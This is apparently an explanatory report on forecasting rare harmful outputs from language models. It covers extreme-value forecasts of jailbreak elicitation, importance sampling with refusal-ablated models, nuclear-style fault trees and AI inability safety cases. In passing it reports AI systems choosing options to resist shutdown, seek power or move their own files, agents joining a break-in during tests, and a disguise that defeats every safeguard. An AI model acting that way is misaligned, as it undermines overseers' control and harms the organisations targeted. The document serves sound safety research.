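The researchers first estimate the elicitation probability of each query in a test set. They can collect many answers and count the harmful ones, but 1,000 answers are too few to estimate a probability of one in a million. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, they can calculate its probability directly. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence, even if it never appears in the collected answers.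 This takes little compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information.

Next, they look at the queries with the largest probabilities. A probability can't exceed 1, so they convert each probability $p$ into a score with no upper limit, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They then assume that the highest scores follow the extreme value pattern with a shape parameter of zero, in which the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially. If $p_n$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, this implies

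$$-\ln p_n \approx C\,n^{-\beta}.$$

The largest probabilities in the test determine $C$ and $\beta$, and the formula gives a forecast for any larger $n$. The researchers expected this pattern partly by analogy with training, where a language model's average prediction error falls as a power of the computation used. Picking the best of $n$ queries is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is loose, so the main evidence for the formula is how well it predicts.

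Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries written to get help with a weapon. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$), and the tenth highest is one in a million ($10^{-6}$). So about one query in 100 reaches $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore shrinks the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. According to the formula, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase.

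| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 6.5% |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 45% |

A thousand attackers sending 1,000 queries each would make a million queries. The most effective of these is forecast to get a harmful answer about once in 15 tries, although no query in the test did so more than once in 10,000.

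The developer can also forecast the chance that at least one of the million queries gets a harmful answer. If the model answers each query once, this is $1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. The fitted curve gives an expected total of about 1.3 harmful answers and about a 72% chance of at least one. The worst query contributes only 5% of the expected total, and the rest comes from thousands of queries that each almost never elicit a harmful answer.

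These forecasts are sensitive to the test data. If the tenth-highest probability had been one in 100,000, the forecast for the highest probability among a million queries would fall from 6.5% to 0.9%. If it had been one in ten million, the forecast would rise to 18%. A real fit would use more than two points, so it would be less sensitive to any one of them.

### How large the errors were

To test the method on dangerous information, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about biological and chemical substances. They removed queries that contained a key word from the answer. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions from which Anthropic had developed them.

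They also tested for misaligned choices. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a user's first message, and combined them with multiple-choice questions. In each question, one option was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to seek power, resist a shutdown or move its own files elsewhere.

The baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the scores instead of only the highest. The table gives the average errors as factors, so an error of 10 means that a forecast was ten times too high or too low. (The researchers averaged the errors on a logarithmic scale.)

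| Behaviour | Quantity | Error of the forecast | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | Highest probability for any query | 50 | 240 |
| Dangerous information | Share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous information | Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 330 |
| Misaligned choice | Highest probability for any query | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choice | Share of queries above a set probability | 11 | 12,500 |

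A minority of very bad forecasts produced the average error of a factor of 50, which would make the forecasts useless for many purposes. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases, and Anthropic reports 86% for forecasts such as those that use 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

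The small errors for misaligned choices overstate how well the method forecasts rare behaviour, because many of the probabilities were already high in the test. In the important cases, where no system prompt in the test made the misaligned option more likely than not, the average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

Most of the tests on dangerous information used one exact sentence or keyword as a shortcut. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that included the key information. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave an error of about 3. This was the most realistic test, but a few hundred answers can only measure fairly common behaviour.

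For the weapon claim, the most relevant quantity is the chance of at least one harmful answer. Forecasts of that chance are typically off by a factor of 20, so a validator who needs it to be below 1% should want a forecast well under 0.05%.

### Estimating the probability of an output nobody has seen

These forecasts would be more useful if testers could measure small elicitation probabilities without fixing the exact wording in advance. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler version of this problem at the Alignment Research Center in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They did so partly because some behaviours would be unacceptable even once after release, and developers can't rely on training to make them rare enough.

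The experiments used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and inputs made of randomly chosen tokens. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs, so ordinary random sampling would usually not produce the event even once.

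One approach was importance sampling, which draws samples from a different distribution where the event is common and then corrects for the change. If $P(x)$ is the original probability of a sample $x$, $Q(x)$ is its probability under the new distribution, and $h(x)$ is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

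For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 samples produce the event, and each of those samples was 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution than under the one used for sampling. The estimate is $100 \times 10^{-5} / 1{,}000$, or one in a million. Sampling directly from the original distribution would take a million runs on average to produce the event once.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need to find any inputs that cause the event, as importance sampling does. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it chose a token. They split each record into two uncorrelated parts and combined the first part from one input with the second part from another. With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of them that would make the model choose the target token.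 The method needs the two parts to be independent, but uncorrelated parts are not always independent.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because searching for examples can fail. Their example was a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random. Dangerous behaviour that depends on a secret trigger would be similarly hard to find by searching, but treating the outputs as random would not give its probability.

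The experiment was only a first step, because a developer could block a single forbidden token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses another method based on activations in the same setting, while other researchers have moved on to studying full answers.

### Learning from a less safe version

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to full answers. The researchers find the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing and partly remove it. The altered model complies more often, so they reweight its answers by how likely the original model was to write them. Another model judges which answers are harmful.

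The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than sampling the original model for similar accuracy. With 500 answers, the researchers could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They checked their estimates against 10,000 answers per query from the original model, leaving out queries that produced no harmful answer in that sample. The comparison therefore supports the method down to roughly one in 10,000, but some of its estimates are far lower. If the altered model rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that the original would, an estimate can be much too low without any sign of the error.

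In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also start from an altered model, but they test a series of blends between it and the original. They blend Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with a version that no longer refuses, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original increases, so they extend the line to estimate the original's rate. For example, if a blend that is 60% original complies 10% of the time and one that is 70% original complies 1% of the time, the estimated rate for the original is one in 100,000.

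Pernice and Aranguri tested this on requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to identify which of these it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling. But the score they used measures only whether riskier requests rank higher, so a method could rank every request correctly and still give probabilities that are all ten times too low. They also caution that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

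Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using an altered one, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They regularly shift sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives on safety-related tasks.

The rarest language model behaviour estimated so far comes from a toy problem. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Their method cuts a story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and favours versions that score higher, then corrects for this preference. They compared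 it with 4.2 million ordinary samples, which used about the same number of tokens. The ordinary samples contained few or no examples of the most extreme texts, while the new method produced examples across the whole range. In their lay summary, they say that 8 million generations were enough to study texts with properties they estimate occur once in 100 trillion samples.

Nobody can check that figure by ordinary sampling. When Dorman and colleagues used only half of each run, some of the estimates for the rarest texts changed by almost 100%, so they claim only that these estimates are probably the right order of magnitude. The extreme texts were often nonsense that repeated one syllable dozens of times, which the formula scored as difficult prose. A validator would have to read the rare outputs before treating a high score as dangerous.

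Readability also suits the method because it changes gradually, so the sampler can move in steps from slightly difficult to very difficult text. If a judge scores every answer as either harmful or harmless, the sampler gets no guidance until it finds a harmful one. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a substitute score that rises smoothly as answers get closer to the behaviour of interest.

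### Checking a forecast part of the way

These methods let a validator compare forecasts with results before any catastrophe. A developer could use 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 100,000, then run the 100,000 and check how close the forecast was. If the developer did this for many behaviours, the validator could count how often the result exceeded the forecast, much as a bank counts exceedances. Because these failures happen in a laboratory, many can occur without hurting anyone.

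In Anthropic's tests on dangerous information, the method's forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. A central estimate should be too low about half the time, so the method was somewhat cautious. But a validator would prefer an upper limit that the result exceeds only, say, one time in 20, and the researchers left uncertainty estimates for later work.

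After release, the developer could continue checking by forecasting the highest elicitation probability at a million queries and at ten million, measuring it on samples of real traffic, and restricting the model if the probability rose faster than expected. The Anthropic researchers suggest this kind of monitoring. It would be ordinary outcomes analysis, but it would test only a claim about what the model writes.

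The checks still cover far fewer queries than normal use. The longest forecast of a highest probability went from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. Going from 1,000 queries to a year's traffic of 365 billion is a factor of 365 million. The Anthropic researchers seem too optimistic in thinking that their forecasts could extend to billions of queries because this adds only a little to the line on a logarithmic plot. The checks cover about three of the eight and a half powers of ten, and a different mechanism could take over in the rest. A hidden weakness that one query in a billion triggers would probably not appear at any scale the researchers tested.

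### What the forecasts leave out

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and small differences can matter a great deal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used another model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is too small to check, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner.

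They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This is limited evidence, because they divided the requests at random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups. The second group was also only 2.3 times as large as the first. A harder test would be to forecast from one set of topics to another, or from requests written by a model to requests from real users.

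The forecasts also treat queries as independent draws, so they don't cover attackers who build each attempt on the last one.

The experiments mostly concern single answers, while AI agents may take hundreds of steps and use other software. Pernice and Aranguri say their method could apply to any test that ends in a pass or a fail, including a long conversation, but they tried it only on single requests. Importance sampling gets harder as runs get longer, because the correction multiplies together one ratio per token. Over thousands of tokens, a few samples can get nearly all the weight. For conversations, the researchers would also need a realistic model of how a user replies.

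Finally, these methods forecast harmful answers rather than harm itself. In most of the tests on dangerous information, the answer was a short fact, such as the name of an ingredient, that would not by itself get anyone past a serious difficulty. A validator can therefore infer very little about the chance of an attack from a forecast of a 72% chance of at least one such answer. A very low forecast would be more informative if every route to the harm required at least one answer that the judge counts as harmful. But a person could piece together the same help from many answers that each look harmless, and none of these methods would count them.

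## Building the probability from steps that can be observed

A harmful answer is one step towards an attack. Somebody has to want a weapon, get the answer past the safeguards, build the weapon and use it. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when pumps and valves failed often enough to count but severe reactor accidents were too rare. They drew the chain of events that leads to an accident, estimated the probability of each step, and multiplied those probabilities together.

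### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches each time a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that a fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a failure back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. If the failure requires several faults at once, they meet at an AND gate and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one fault is enough, they meet at an OR gate, and the probabilities roughly add up when the faults are rare.

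Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, and the core overheats if both fail and nobody restores the power in time. A generator fails to start 2% of the time and stops running 1% of the time, so it fails about 3% of the time in all. If the generators fail independently, both fail 0.09% of the time. If engineers are too slow to restore the power in one case out of ten, the yearly frequency of core damage by this route is

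$$0.05 \times 0.0009 \times 0.1 = 4.5 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about once in 220,000 years. Nobody could observe a frequency that low, but engineers can start a generator 1,000 times and count the failures. A full analysis adds up all the routes to core damage.

Each probability has to account for the steps before it. A storm that cuts the power also slows repairs, so the one-in-ten figure must apply to repairs after a power cut caused by a storm.

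### The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

Combining the probabilities of small malfunctions into the probability of a disaster took more than 20 years to produce a usable result. A statistician at General Electric, which ran the US government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed the method in 1953. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that the company gave up on realistic figures within eight months, partly because the statisticians didn't know reactors and the engineers didn't know statistics. In 1965 a contractor put the yearly probability of a catastrophic accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors at the time, blamed much of the error on accidents in which one cause disables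 several systems.

The commission tried again in 1972 and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, supported the project but wondered, according to the American Nuclear Society, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" More than 50 people worked on the study for three years and analysed two reactors in detail. The NRC, which had taken over regulation by then, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

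The study shifted engineers' attention from the sudden break of a large pipe to small leaks, which Rasmussen's team found mattered more. The team also identified the loss of all electrical power as an important danger, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988. The team estimated that serious accidents were more frequent than experts had expected, but that most were less harmful. An analyst can rank dangers in this way even if the probabilities are only roughly right.

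The commission also used the results to reassure people, which required more accuracy. Its chairman told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. Unlike poker odds, which are known exactly, the odds of a reactor accident depended on hundreds of uncertain estimates.

After a congressman complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven experts to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error range was too narrow. The data were sparse, some of the statistics were wrong, and nobody had found a good way to quantify failures with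 a shared cause. Other errors raised the estimate. For example, Rasmussen's team didn't account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as operators had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

The reviewers also pointed out that nobody can prove such a tree is complete. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes added as little risk as the study claimed. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could use the method to show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than the limit set by experience. If he was right, a validator can't use a chain of steps to justify a much lower probability of harm than a clean record already supports.

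Others defended the numbers. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the average estimate of risk was most likely 12 times too high, but also that the error ranges were 13 times too narrow. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), the electricity industry's research institute accepted in a report that the ranges were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and warned against uncritical use of the absolute figures.

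### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, and the backup pumps didn't work because of a maintenance problem. A relief valve correctly opened to lower the pressure, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps the reactor needed, and the fuel began to melt.

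Rasmussen's team knew that a small leak could lead to core damage, and predicted that the containment building would hold in most of the radioactive material if the core was severely damaged. At Three Mile Island, it did. But Bartel notes that their analysis contained no sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off pumps they needed. The reactor also had a different design from the two they had studied.

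The accident therefore supported their view of which accidents mattered, but it also exposed a path they had missed. It was little evidence of whether their frequencies were right, since one accident is consistent with a wide range of frequencies. Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, judged about 40 years later that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". The NRC and the industry could judge this because they had decades of operating data by then. A validator who has to decide before an AI model's release has no such data for judging whether the tree is complete.

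### Safeguards that fail together

At Three Mile Island, one maintenance problem disabled the backup pumps at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can account for most of the estimated probability.

Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards against requests for help with a weapon: the model's training to refuse, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. Each fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability

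$$0.01^3 = 10^{-6},$$

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three, such as a disguise that makes the request look like ordinary chemistry homework. The probability that all three fail becomes

$$0.05 \times 0.01 + (0.95 \times 0.01)^3 \approx 5 \times 10^{-4},$$

or about 5 in 10,000. That is 500 times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A fourth safeguard would hardly help if the same disguise defeated it too. To keep the shared part down to one in a million, at most one failure in 10,000 could have a cause that defeats all the safeguards.

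Testers could easily miss shared failures if they make up 5% of one safeguard's failures. They would need about 2,000 demands to see 20 failures of that safeguard, and there would still be a 36% chance that none of the 20 was shared. The 5% also describes failures that happen by chance. An attacker looks for a disguise that defeats every safeguard, so the share among successful attacks could be far higher.

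### Learning from precursors

A precursor is a lesser event that completes part of the chain leading to the catastrophic harm. The NRC has collected precursors since 1979, on the recommendation of Lewis and colleagues. For its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, it enters what went wrong into the affected plant's risk model and recalculates the probability of core damage. A broken or weakened part counts as a precursor if it raised that probability by at least one in a million.

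Many recent examples are faulty diesel generators. The NRC's 2024 entry for a generator with a failed gasket at the FitzPatrick plant in New York gives a duration of 195 days. Suppose one generator at the invented plant above had been broken for that long. The chance of having no working generator in a power cut during that time would have been 3% instead of 0.09%. The probability of core damage over the period would have been about 80 in a million instead of 2.4 in a million, so engineers can learn from the fault even if no power cut happens. The increase would be smaller at a real plant, which usually has further backups.

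Precursors also improve the estimate for the future. If the generators failed in 60 of 1,000 starts instead of the expected 30, the estimated chance that both fail would rise fourfold, even if they fail independently. When a precursor doesn't fit any branch of the tree, the analysts know a branch is missing.

A validator could draw a similar chain for the weapon harm. The numbers below are invented.

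| Step | Chance of getting this far from the step before | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody seeks help with a weapon | – | 1,000 |
| They get past the safeguards | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| The help gets them past a difficulty that would have stopped them | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| They carry out an attack that kills more than 50 people | 1 in 500 | 0.001 |

The yearly chance of the harm is about 0.1%, well below the illustrative limit of 1%. A developer that monitors its model can check the second row, the number of people who get past the safeguards. If it finds 150 instead of 50, it can triple its estimate before anyone has been hurt. This check is outcomes analysis for part of the chain, though a low count may only mean that attackers have learned to hide.

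The bottom two rows are much harder to check, because the developer would see almost no cases that could show whether they are right. Together they multiply the estimate by 2 in 100,000. If both probabilities are ten times too low, the yearly chance of the harm is 10%.

The averages can also mislead. Suppose ten of the 1,000 people are skilled. They get past the safeguards half the time, and one in ten of those who get past the difficulty carries out an attack. For the other 990, the probabilities are 4.5% and 0.1%. The averages over all 1,000 people are still about 1 in 20 and 1 in 500, but the yearly chance of the harm is now 0.5%, five times the figure from the table, because the people who get past the safeguards are disproportionately those able to carry out an attack.

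Some events in 2026 would count as precursors in a chain leading to harm by AI agents acting on their own. METR, which tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

### Risk models for AI misuse

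*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, describes risk modelling for advanced AI as still nascent compared with other safety-critical fields. One of the more detailed attempts comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates the expected damage per year as

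$$N \times a \times \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B) \times D.$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. The product over the steps $s_i$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, since an attack succeeds only if every step does. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. Every factor in the formula can depend on $B$, the AI's score on a test of hacking ability.

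The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI. They used incident reports, government and police data, and figures from security companies, and one expert checked each model. These data have large gaps because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Sources sometimes give very different values for the same statistic.

The test scores are the only direct measurements of AI's effect. No data connect a score to the success of real attacks, so experts have to estimate the connection. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave a best guess for each factor and each level of AI ability, along with the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They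 then discussed their reasons and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. For quantities, they also differed more as the AI's assumed ability rose. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far apart two estimates can be. Experts whose estimates were far from the group average didn't always give wider ranges to allow for being wrong. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

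Because the work takes experts weeks or months, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other eight attacks. They could compare its estimates with human ones on the ransomware model, where its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's did, in places more than ten times as large.

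Moderate disagreements about individual factors grow quickly when an analyst multiplies the factors together. If each of four factors is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of nine. If all four errors are in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 81. That can happen if one expert is generally pessimistic, or if all the experts share a mistaken idea of what AI can do. Murray and colleagues deal with the first possibility by simulating the result many times and taking all the factors in each run from the same expert, but no simulation can correct for a mistake that all the experts share.

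In the models, current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' reasoning that AI tools can hinder attackers, and partly to those experts' narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the averages. The second cause is an artefact of the method. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the method most useful for helping experts find exactly where they disagree.

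The models also assume that attackers can use all of an AI's abilities, so they don't account for a developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past those safeguards, which red-team results could help estimate. The models don't yet include defenders' responses, and they omit kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online discussion of the work, one critic guessed that analysts would do better to ask experts directly about the outcome they care about. The SaferAI side acknowledged that some experts had found the test tasks irrelevant to the steps they had to estimate, and said it was adding other kinds of evidence.

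Cyberattacks are relatively easy for experts to assess because decades of incidents have been recorded. For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls expert panels the critical source of estimates of how much AI helps. It recommends that panels include experts on the weapons, experts on the defences, and biosecurity experts who can interpret test results. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the NRC's use of expert estimates as a precedent. The precedent is reasonable, but reactor experts can combine their judgement with counts of failed pumps and generators. For biological weapons, experts would have to rely on judgement for nearly every step after someone gets past the safeguards.

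### When the analysis itself may be wrong

An analyst who has multiplied out a chain has the probability of the harm on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very unlikely catastrophes, the chance of a flaw in the analysis can matter more than the result. Let $p$ be the probability that the analysis reports, $q$ the chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and $r$ the probability of the catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then

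$$p\,(1-q) + r\,q.$$

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious error, and that if it does, the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

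The true error rate is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious errors also occur when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

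Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of a flaw. It did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions so far, and nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. Two researchers pointed this out only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, at below one in a trillion.

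Ord and colleagues argue that if a risk estimate close to zero is wrong, the true risk is probably higher, because almost any other value is higher. They say an activity can still pass even though no argument is ever certain, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments are wrong. They praise a later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for giving three arguments, each covering the case where the ones before it fail. But arguments can fail together, just as safeguards can. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and 5% of the flaws affect both, the chance that both fail is about 5 in 100,000, compared with one in a million if the flaws were independent.

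Ord and colleagues think their reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping it won't end the world, because not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also accept that their argument might be flawed. If there were only a 10% chance that they were right, the combined estimate in the example would still be about one in ten million, 100 times the reported figure.

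The weak point of the argument is the probability of the catastrophe if the analysis is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this probability is, yet it determines the answer. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only 2 in a billion. Their argument is therefore better at showing that a very low estimate needs more support than at replacing it.

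For the weapon harm, a validator can use the formula to work out how reliable the analysis would have to be. The chain's estimate is 0.1% a year and the limit is 1%. If the yearly chance of the harm is 5% when the analysis is seriously wrong, the total stays below the limit as long as the chance of a serious error is under about 18%. If the yearly chance of the harm is instead 50% in that case, the chance of a serious error has to be under 1.8%. The second requirement would be hard to defend for a chain that rests mostly on expert judgement, given how many flaws Lewis and colleagues found in a study that took more than 50 people three years.

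## Arguing that the system is not capable of the harm

For the weapon harm to occur, the model's help has to get somebody past a difficulty that would otherwise have stopped them, and this step in the chain depends mainly on what the model can do. In the invented figures, the help made this difference for one in 100 of the people who got past the safeguards. If the model contained so little knowledge that its help made the difference for only one in 10,000, the yearly chance of an attack would fall from 0.1% to 0.001%, even if the safeguards failed as often as before.

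An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm. As the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, people make this argument implicitly whenever they use tests of a model's abilities to show that it is safe. A validator can assess the argument without any record of harm, because testers can measure ability in a laboratory. But the validator must also establish that a system that fails the tests could not cause the harm.

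### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments a developer could make into four types, comparing the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but is firmly committed to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner relies on the judgement of a security firm's manager.

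Control means restrictions on an AI system, such as monitoring, and trustworthiness means that the system reliably behaves as intended. Deference means relying on AI advisers whose judgement is at least as good as that of human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four types of argument, from inability to deference, as systems become more capable. They thought that tests of dangerous abilities could give strong evidence of safety, but they rated the tests' "scalability" as weak. A system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as earning money and copying itself across the internet.

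### The template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which nobody can test directly, and replaces it with narrower claims until it reaches some that a test can settle.

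The developer first lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to \$1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and the target is critical infrastructure, such as the power or water supply. The AI system fails if it lets this person perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to test the system on at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder attacks.

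Testers can't attack a real power station, so they use safe proxy tasks that require similar skills. Here the tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must find text hidden in a practice system. To set the threshold, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same puzzles using only internet search. Testers then run the model alone, run it with some human guidance, or give it to volunteers and measure how much they improve. If the scores stay below the apprentices' level, the developer concludes that the model can't turn a non-expert into an apprentice.

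Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are ways for a claim to be false despite the evidence.

| Step | Claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list includes the easiest serious attacks | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | A system that fails the puzzles can't help with a real attack | Evaluators choose puzzles that the model is bad at |
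| Threshold | An apprentice's score marks the point where help becomes dangerous | Volunteers in a study lack a real attacker's motives |
| Test result | The score reflects what the model can do | Attackers have better training data than the testers |

The tests cover only attacks that resemble known ones. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer monitor the model after release, revise the argument when something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. They admit that the harm could come faster than the response and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. For a catastrophic harm, this part of the argument works only if a precursor appears before the harm does.

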